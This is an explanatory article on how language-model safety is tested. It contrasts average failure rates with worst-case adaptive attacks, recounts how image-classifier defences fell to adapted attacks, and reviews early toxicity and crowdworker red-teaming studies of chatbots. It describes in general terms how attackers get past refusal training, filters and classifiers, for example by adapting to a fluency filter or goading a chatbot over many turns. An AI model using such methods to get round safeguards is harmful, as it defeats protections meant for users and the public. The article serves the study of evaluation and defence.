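# Average scores and worst-case attacks in the early safety testing of language models

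## Two ways to score a safety test

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT on these models, and before releasing one they test whether it will produce harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon or help with a fraud. Testers usually send the model a set of requests and record the share it handles badly. That share is an average, and the practice of reporting averages comes from machine learning, the field that builds the models. Computer security engineers instead ask what a capable attacker who has studied the system can make it do. They count one reliable way in as a failure, however many ordinary users the system has served without trouble.

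A model can have an excellent average score and still fail against a worst-case attack. For example, a model that refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests has a failure rate of only 0.1%, but if anybody can copy the remaining request from a web forum, the refusals do little to stop a person who wants the answer. Early safety tests of language models nevertheless relied mostly on averages.

### Held-out tests

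Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by the holdout method. They split a collection of examples in two, train the model on one part, and keep the other part, the held-out test set, out of training so that they can estimate how the model does on new inputs of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the resulting score as

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

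where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ the right answer, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. In a safety test the simplest loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else, and the average loss is then just the failure rate.

The score on the $n$ test examples matters mainly as an estimate of the average loss on future inputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that it can be read this way if the developers did not use the test examples to build the model, the examples are independent draws from the same fixed distribution as future inputs, and there are enough of them. Researchers often don't fully meet the first condition, because whole fields reuse the same benchmarks for years. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if a team keeps choosing the model with the lowest test error, that error will end up below the model's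 true error, sometimes far below.

For safety, the fixed distribution is the bigger problem. Assuming one is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten digits, since people don't change their handwriting because the program has improved. But a person who wants forbidden instructions does change the request after a refusal. The inputs then depend on the model, and the test set is no longer a sample of them. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST gave separate names to accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, the trade publication Executive Gov reported. The distinction is useful, but an attacker looks for questions that differ from the tested ones in whatever way gets past the model's refusals.

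### Threat models and adaptive attackers

Before testing a system, security engineers write down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for researchers proposing defences for image classifiers, argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is barely scientific, because either no experiment could refute it or a trivial one would. An attacker with no limits, for example, could rewrite the model's parameters. The limits in a threat model also apply to critics of a defence. If its designers claim that it withstands alterations up to a certain size, an attack that needs a larger alteration may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

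In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) wrote such a statement for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Their attacker sends one message in a chat and may inspect the model's internals, but cannot delete the operator's standing instructions or begin the model's answer for it. The message must be fluent enough to pass a filter that admits 99.9% of ordinary text. The researchers also counted the computation each attack used.

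Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows nearly everything about a system. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures all of the system except the key. An army can change a key overnight but needs years to replace a design. Carlini and colleagues applied Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They say a defender may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

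An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Testers leave this step out when they use a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts written before the system under test existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained that research on language models had returned to static testing, reusing prompts that had worked against earlier models. Cryptographers, by contrast, define security against every possible attacker within a stated limit on computing power.

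The fluency filter that Boreiko and colleagues built shows how much the difference can matter. Without the filter, their strongest attack in its original form succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, averaged over ten models. The filter stopped almost all of those messages, but when the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, it succeeded for 82%. A tester who had run only the original attack would have thought the filter was a nearly complete defence, though it gave little protection against the adapted attack.

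### How assistants learn to refuse

Most assistants learned to refuse through the same training that made them useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices and so score any answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers tend to score higher. If the people comparing answers prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse that request and, ideally, similar ones. A common measure of the outcome is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the model declines. The training improves the average score across the requests developers include. It does not specifically target the requests on which the model does worst unless someone finds them and adds them. Boreiko and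 colleagues accordingly describe safety tuning as giving average-case safety, which does not extend to someone actively trying to get round it.

### Three kinds of risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the machine-learning standard and the security standard into one notation. In a slightly simplified form, let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $A$ the set of inputs that the threat model lets an attacker use. Average risk is the expected loss over $D$:

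$$R_{\text{average}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(x)]$$

Worst-case risk is the largest loss anywhere in $A$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{x\in A}\ \ell(x)$$

Researchers who study image classifiers mostly use a hybrid, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

$$R_{\text{hybrid}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(x')\Big]$$

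Here $N(x)$ is a small neighbourhood of $x$, for example every picture that differs from the original by no more than a few shades in any pixel. The tester samples ordinary pictures, looks for the most damaging alteration within each one's neighbourhood, and averages the damage. An altered picture that fools the classifier is an adversarial example. Because the changes are too slight to notice, the correct label stays the same and the tester knows when the classifier is wrong. Keeping the neighbourhood small also makes the search feasible, since it would be impossible to search all possible pictures.

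Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful requests, and the model answers one of them as written. For 200 of the requests, including that one, at least one rewording from a permitted list gets an answer. With a loss of 1 for each harmful answer, average risk is 0.001, hybrid risk is 0.2 and worst-case risk is 1. Worst-case risk is a blunt measure, because probably every released model would score 1 under a threat model that gives the attacker enough freedom. Testers who work to the security standard therefore tend to grade the severity of the answers they obtained or report the effort it took to get them.

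Average risk is also easier to measure than the two maxima. The loss on a held-out set is an unbiased estimate of average risk and becomes more accurate with more examples. No comparable estimate exists for a maximum. Any attack that a tester runs gives only a lower bound on the damage a better attack could do, so a low score can come from either a strong defence or a weak test. Uesato and colleagues called the gap between true and measured adversarial risk a model's obscurity to the attack, and several published image defences scored well mostly because of this gap.

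Reports of red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults, usually give an attack success rate. It sounds like a worst-case measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is ordinarily the fraction of attack *goals* met, where a goal is one harmful request on a list. If $s_{ik}$ is 1 when the $k$-th attempt at goal $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then over $n$ goals with $K$ attempts each

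$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k\le K}\ s_{ik}$$

This is a hybrid score, which takes the maximum for each goal and then averages across goals. A rate of 5% over 100 goals means the attacker obtained five things the developer wanted to withhold, and whether that is a good result depends on what those five things were.

The choice of $K$ can change the score greatly. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% based on its best answer out of 392, while its rival scored 31% based on a single answer. The original researchers had concluded that the higher-scoring method was more effective.

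### What 2,000 clean answers prove

Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 harmful prompts, drawn independently from the kind the developer expects it to receive, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0015. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.15%. Medical statisticians use the shortcut $3/n$ for the same bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of drug studies, recommends it to reviewers who might otherwise conclude that a drug has no side effects because none were recorded.

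A rate of 0.15% still allows 1,500 failures in a million similar requests, but the true number could be zero, and the test cannot distinguish the two. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate expected incidents. It presents this estimate as a first approximation, which assumes that requests are independent and that nobody is adapting to the model.

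Now suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the developer makes 1,000 independent tries. The chance of seeing at least one failure is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, so more than a third of such tests would find none. The expected number of failures is exactly one, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains this mistake in a footnote about a million queries with a one-in-a-million failure rate, where the chance of at least one failure is again about 63%.

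Their experiment shows what small samples can miss. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. With the randomness switched off and one answer per request, two of the models looked about equally safe, with Llama-3.1-8B giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

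These results call for some caution because an automated judge graded the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would count as failures even if every answer were harmless. The lowest result, 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

Developers can learn more from a sample than the simple bound allows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, took the ten highest values, and extrapolated their trend to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. Their method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test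 queries, and their misuse forecasts apply to people who do not adapt.

### Searching instead of sampling

This arithmetic assumes that inputs arrive at random. In an extreme case given by Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, and a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. But an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random. Suppose a system has 30 on-off switches and fails in exactly one of their roughly one billion combinations. A random tester would need about a billion tries on average, while someone who flips one switch at a time and can see whether each flip brings the system closer to failing needs about 30. Without that feedback, searching is little better than random sampling, so a defence can look strong merely because it hides the feedback from one kind of attack.

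*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared how many episodes random testing and a targeted search needed to find a failure in simulated agents. When the task was to keep a humanoid body standing, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to find a fall, across five trained agents. The researchers then trained a separate network on the failures of earlier, clumsier versions of each agent to predict which starting positions were dangerous, and they tested the most dangerous-looking positions first. The median dropped to 33 episodes. On a simulated driving task, it dropped from 1,000 to 5. Both methods tested the same agents, so the underlying failure rates were the same.

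*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. It compares random distortions of photographs, such as artificial snow, with versions of the same distortions that a program has optimised against the classifier. The random distortions barely affected the classifiers, but the optimised snow led to confident errors even though it was lighter than the random snow.

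An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also send it again or post it for others, which changes the mix of requests the model receives. The bound of 1,500 failures per million applied only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover a million copies of one successful prompt.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Average risk is the right measure for harms that add up. If an assistant insults one user in 10,000 or gives a wrong drug dose at some steady rate, the total damage is roughly that rate times the number of conversations. A worst-case test would add little about the insults, since a user who works hard to make a model rude is usually the only person who reads the result. Averages over ordinary requests also show how much usefulness a model loses by being cautious, whereas a model that refuses everything gets a perfect worst-case score for harmfulness despite being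 useless.

Worst-case risk is a suitable measure for harms where one successful attack is enough. Someone who wants working instructions for a chemical weapon needs them only once, so a 99.9% refusal rate offers little protection if they can keep trying. Jones and colleagues say that a single failure can be catastrophic for such high-stakes risks.

An average could in principle account for these harms too, if somebody assigned them a large enough loss. Uesato and colleagues, in their work on simulated agents, imagine a car company that counts one at-fault crash as outweighing 100 million miles of faultless driving. Expected loss is then a sensible measure. The problem is more with sampling than with using an average, because the company would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it crashes less than once in that distance.

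Worst-case testing can help even where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary has tried hard to make a system fail and could not, there is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either. The strength of this evidence depends on how capable the adversary is. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but it may give no indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

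## Image-classifier defences that failed when attackers adapted, 2013 to 2020

Researchers found the gap between average and worst-case scores in image classifiers years before anyone tested a chat assistant. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took networks that did well on held-out pictures and used a program to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every network and every picture they tried, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after such changes.

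"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2013) reported on a small network that misread only 1.54% of held-out handwritten digits. Altering its training digits by an average of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, was enough to make it misread all of them. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, so neither a held-out test nor a test with random noise would have revealed the problem. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained separately on different examples, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

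Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who first presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013, came to the subject from computer security, where companies already used trained classifiers to catch spam and malware. They wanted designers to attack their own classifiers and consider the results when choosing between models. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, an attacker with full knowledge of one classifier could alter a digit that people plainly saw as a 3 so that the classifier reliably labelled it a 7.

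Why would such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the largely linear behaviour of the networks. A linear model computes a score as a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixels by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

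$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

When all the weights have the same size $m$, this equals $n\varepsilon m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon m$. For a digit with 784 pixels, the chosen shifts move the score 28 times as far as random ones. Real networks are only roughly linear, but the calculation shows how a change too small to see in any one pixel can still change the network's answer. Goodfellow and his co-authors also proposed a remedy, adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

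### How a defence can hide a weakness

Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, the rate at which the network's loss changes as each pixel changes. A program can use the gradient to alter an image in small steps, each chosen to raise the loss and move the network closer to a mistake.

A defence can hide the gradient that an attack program follows without correcting the network's mistakes. If a designer rounds the network's scores, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves them unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the program has nothing to follow. Yet the network still gets nearly all the same pictures wrong. An attacker can find them by trying slightly larger changes, or by working on a copy of the network without the rounding.

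Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can obscure the gradient. Rounding and similar operations make the gradient vanish or point the wrong way. Random steps make it vary between runs. Long chains of processing can make it vanish or explode. Designers sometimes obscured the gradient on purpose, but often they had just added a step that seemed sensible, such as cleaning up a picture before classifying it.

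The paper also lists symptoms that a reader could spot in a defence's own results. Results are suspicious if an attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access, or if random guessing finds errors that a gradient search missed. The clearest symptom is an attack that still fails when it may change the picture without limit. The attacker could then replace the picture altogether, so anything short of complete success means the attack is broken.

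### Three rounds of retesting

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten methods that seven recent papers had proposed for spotting altered pictures. They considered an attacker who did not know the detector existed, one who knew its type but not its exact parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Even against the first, six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector caught 99% of the pictures made with simple older attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

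An attacker with full knowledge of the defences got past all ten detectors. One network, trained to recognise altered images of digits, had caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of the defence. An attack aimed at the defended network succeeded every time, and the average change to the images was only about 10% larger than before. Another detector worked on the digit images because their border pixels are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had changed those pixels. It could not tell altered colour photographs from ordinary ones.

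The detector that best resisted Carlini and Wagner's attacks ran each picture through the network many times, with random parts switched off, and flagged pictures that gave inconsistent results. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in their first tailored attack. They then replaced a badly chosen objective in their attack program and succeeded 98% of the time. The defence still had some effect, because the changes to digits had to be nearly twice as large as for an undefended network and were close to becoming visible. But a tester who stopped after the first attack would have thought the defence much stronger than it was.

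A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defences could resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out and cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

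Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time. One defence they tested cleaned each picture with a second network before classifying it. It had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know which defence they faced. In their replication, its accuracy was 75% against attacks built for the undefended classifier, and 0% when they attacked the cleaner and the classifier as a single network.

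In response to these results, more defence papers included an adaptive attack, rising from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with adaptive tests by their own designers, and got round every one using existing techniques. Some designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an older defence, and others had stopped their attacks too early. One team reported 48% accuracy for a group of networks trained to differ from one another, but its attack had taken only ten steps. Larger steps cut the accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

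The table gives some of the results. In each retest the attacker could change any pixel by up to about 3% of its range, except for the group of diverse networks, where the limit was 1%.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
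| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures before classifying them | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Group of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |
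| Blending each picture with others | about 57% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 47% | Uesato and colleagues |

The main defence to withstand adapted attacks was the version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had developed. Uesato and colleagues had no prior reason to think that it was hiding its gradient, but they checked by attacking it with a method that does not need one. Only 0.2% of all the pictures withstood the ordinary attack but were mislabelled under the new one. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence far from conclusive. The protection was also modest, since the network labelled only 47% of the pictures correctly under attack. An attacker could therefore make it mislabel more than half of them with changes that people would hardly notice.

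Two defences in the table combined adversarial training with an extra idea and were weaker than adversarial training alone. In both, the extra idea interfered with the attack that generated the training images, so the network trained on weak adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all of them does not prove that every defence of the period was equally bad. They chose the defences before knowing the results, however, and reported every case. They did not claim that all the ideas were worthless. The designers of one defence seemed to them to have done everything right. That defence fell from 30% to 11%, and they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

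### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues drew on this experience to advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences once they finish them. Designers should attack the complete system, including any step that cleans or filters the input, and adapt the attack to that system. Running a published attack with its default settings is a weak test, because its authors tuned those settings on older defences.

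Much of the guide explains how to detect a faulty attack. If doubling the number of search steps still raises the success rate, the search had not finished. An attack adapted to the defence should succeed more often than any attack that is not. The success rate should also rise to 100% as the attacker gains more freedom. Trying five nearly identical attacks adds little, since whatever stops one will probably stop them all.

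One rule concerns averages directly. Let $c(x_i,a)$ be 1 if the network still labels picture $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Many papers reported the lowest average that any single attack achieved:

$$\min_a\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i,a)$$

The guide recommends taking the most successful attack for each picture and averaging afterwards:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_a\ c(x_i,a)$$

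If one attack fools the classifier on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the first formula gives 50% accuracy and the second gives 0%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on each picture, so the second number is the relevant one.

Uesato and colleagues added that designers should ask, before running any test, whether their attack would find inputs that break the model if such inputs existed. Designers can often answer this by looking at how the defence works. This favours simple defences, whose failures an ordinary attack is likely to expose, over complicated ones that might be strong but that nobody knows how to test.

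Mathematical proofs can guarantee that a defence will withstand certain attacks, but the guarantees are limited. According to Carlini and colleagues, the available proofs usually show that no change below a certain size can alter the labels of a specific set of pictures, and they don't cover new pictures that users submit. In 2019 the best defences without proofs also appeared to resist far more than anyone could prove. The guide by Carlini and colleagues therefore relies on researchers' effort and honesty, and they warn that completing its checklist is not enough. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences failed at least one.

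### A leaderboard for robustness

Adapting an attack by hand takes skill and time, and results from different teams are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of several different attacks that users don't need to adjust. *RobustBench* (2020) created a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard became the most widely used benchmark in the field, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

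The package dealt with some of the most common faults that the retests had exposed, such as badly chosen settings and collections of near-identical attacks. It ran the same attacks on every model, so a higher score was more likely to reflect a better model than a weaker test. It also let people without years of experience in breaking defences run a respectable test.

The leaderboard's standard attacks were not adapted to each defence. AutoAttack generates new pictures for each network, but designers know its methods in advance and can build something that happens to defeat them. A leaderboard score is therefore best read as an upper limit on a model's robustness. Weeks before AutoAttack appeared, Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they attacked. The issue was disputed at the time, and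 *RobustBench* thanks its reviewers for helping to make its discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks more balanced.

Ranking models by robustness also draws attention away from the accuracy they lose on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* criticises the leaderboard for including no ordinary models for comparison. It adds them and finds that recent robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap, but that it is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

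### Tiny changes and real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" with no connection to a particular security problem. The usual rules gave the attacker a randomly chosen picture and allowed only slight changes to it, limits that few real attackers face.

Gilmer and colleagues' example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible. Pirates in fact crop the video or film a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues set out a range of possible rules for what an attacker may do, from changes that nobody can detect, through changes that preserve the content,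 to complete freedom over the input. They asked researchers who claim a security purpose to name at least one realistic situation that fits the rules they study. They exempted earlier work on spam and malware, which had usually done so.

This criticism came from within the field. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the research on small changes, co-wrote both the criticism and the 2019 guide, which accepts much of the point. The guide calls the small-change threat model highly limited but defends it as a precise exercise, arguing that a network that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

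That argument justifies the attacks better than it justifies the defences. A network that fails when the attacker can barely change the picture will also fail when the attacker has more freedom, but one that survives tiny changes may still fail on a cropped picture. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against changes measured in one way gives only limited protection against changes measured in another. Years of progress on the standard benchmark could therefore do little to improve the software that looks for pirated boxing matches.

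### From pictures to text

The lesson about adaptation also applies to language models. Gilmer and colleagues observed that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A static list of jailbreak prompts is such a procedure, so a model can learn to refuse everything on the list and remain vulnerable to new prompts. When researchers retested twelve language-model defences in 2025, they found the same pattern of failure against adaptive attacks.

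The assumption that an attacker makes only small changes to an existing input transferred poorly to language models. A person who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot has no original message to stay close to and can write anything, which puts them near the unrestricted end of Gilmer and colleagues' range. Adversarial training is also somewhat less appealing for chatbots, because nobody can list every way of asking for something. With images, developers could define the permitted changes exactly and search among them during training.

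Scoring also became harder, because a chatbot's answer cannot be checked against a correct label. A person or another model has to judge whether the answer to a disguised request is harmful.

Finally, gradients are a much poorer guide for automated attacks on text than on images, because a program can make a pixel 1% brighter but has no equivalent small change to make to a word. A failed automated attack was therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier, especially since a person could attack the model without a program by rewording a request.

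## InstructGPT and the toxicity tests it inherited, 2019 to 2022

By 2022 researchers tested language models for offensive output in two main ways. They gave a model a large fixed set of prompts and had a program score its responses, or they paid people to provoke it. OpenAI used fixed prompts to test InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3, about as toxic, or much more toxic, depending on a single sentence that the testers put before each prompt.

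### Half-sentences from the web

Before InstructGPT, language models mostly continued text that a user had begun. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test for this use in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and gave models the first half to complete. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers oversampled them by taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. This produced about 100,000 prompts, some 22,000 of which were themselves toxic.

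Perspective API, a commercial program for spotting abusive comments, did the scoring. It estimates the probability that readers would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They also judged by hand 100 outputs from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and agreed with the program on 80% of them. Earlier studies had found that such programs overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity. They also rely heavily on swearwords, so they can miss an insult that contains none.

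Because a model picks its words partly at random, Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and kept the highest score. If $t(y_{ik})$ is the score of the $k$-th continuation of prompt $i$, the expected maximum toxicity over $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k\le 25}\ t(y_{ik})$$

For GPT-3 this was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

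The expected maximum is a hybrid score like the attack success rate, but it covers only random variation in the model's outputs, because nobody reads the output and rewords the prompt. It is still much more demanding than a test with one sample per prompt. A 50% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries is compatible with a rate of only about 2.7% per try, so a single-sample test could have made GPT-3 look far safer.

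The number of samples also matters when comparing methods for reducing a model's toxicity. Unmodified GPT-2 wrote something toxic for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced this to 43%, and further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. PPLM, a method that steers the model's internal calculations while it writes, seemed to do best at 17%. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it. With 25, its rate could have been as high as 37%, so these figures don't establish that it beat further training.

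None of the methods eliminated toxic output. For 327 of the prompts, every model, including the modified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts looked harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". An attacker could have built on these patterns, but Gehman and colleagues wanted prompts that occur naturally. They contrasted theirs with the nonsensical strings that Wallace and colleagues had found in 2019 for triggering toxic output from GPT-2.

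Other developers soon adopted the test. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, used the same prompts and scorer and cited earlier studies that had done so. The *GLaM* researchers wrote that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. Anthropic used the prompts to test its own assistant in 2022.

### Paying people to beat a filter

Researchers at Facebook developed the other kind of test and named it after a secure programming contest. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. Companies use such classifiers to moderate forums and filter chatbot output.

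They trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and on held-out comments it scored 83.4 on a measure called F1. This combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's warnings that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of offensive messages that it catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier scored 83.4%, where 100% is perfect. This was strong for the time and higher than the score of a simpler classifier the researchers tried.

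Dinan and colleagues then asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. Each worker could score up to five points and had two tries at each point. The workers saw the classifier's result after every message, so they could learn what it missed. They scored 4.56 points on average.

The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, and asked for new attacks. They repeated this after the second round. The workers' average fell to 2.56 points in round two and 1.6 in round three. Retraining had made the classifier harder to beat, though workers still won about a third of the points.

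In another round, the researchers let workers attack in the middle of a conversation. The average rose to 2.89, although the classifier had been trained on all three earlier rounds. This small change to the threat model undid much of the improvement because the classifier had only learned to judge messages one at a time. A sentence such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but can be cruel as the answer to certain questions.

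For comparison, Dinan and colleagues also asked workers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and trained a second classifier on those. The table compares the two approaches after three rounds.

| Training messages, added to the Wikipedia comments | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offensive messages | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Messages that had fooled earlier classifiers | 83.7 | 67.6 |

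A developer who looked only at the ordinary messages would have chosen the classifier that did much worse against attacks. The ordinary messages contained far more swearing, which is easy to detect. People trying to get past the classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge about the world. Training on their messages made the classifier more robust but lowered its F1 on the original Wikipedia comments by about five points.

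### Provoking a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked crowdworkers to attack chatbots directly, rather than a classifier that only judges messages people write. The workers held 14-turn conversations, tried to goad the chatbot into offensive replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Other workers then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations.

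The workers' success rate rose as they did more of these tasks, and from the early turns of a conversation to the later ones. Xu and colleagues thought the workers were discovering the particular chatbot's weaknesses. Many workers began by swearing, which existing filters could easily catch. When the researchers advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead, they swore less and got more offensive replies.

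To compare chatbots, the researchers set aside 180 of these conversations, asked each chatbot to write the next reply, and had three people judge each reply. They also ran a more conventional test in which a program scored replies to ordinary small talk. BlenderBot, Facebook's leading chatbot, had only 1.8% of its replies flagged by the program, but people judged 55% of its replies acceptable in the conversations written by attackers.

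The two figures come from different judges, so the gap between them is not exact. It is more informative to compare BlenderBot with an earlier version that had learned only from Reddit. The program flagged 8.1% of the earlier version's replies to small talk, and training on friendlier conversations cut that share by more than three quarters. Under attack, however, the earlier version did about as well as the finished one, with 57% of its replies acceptable.

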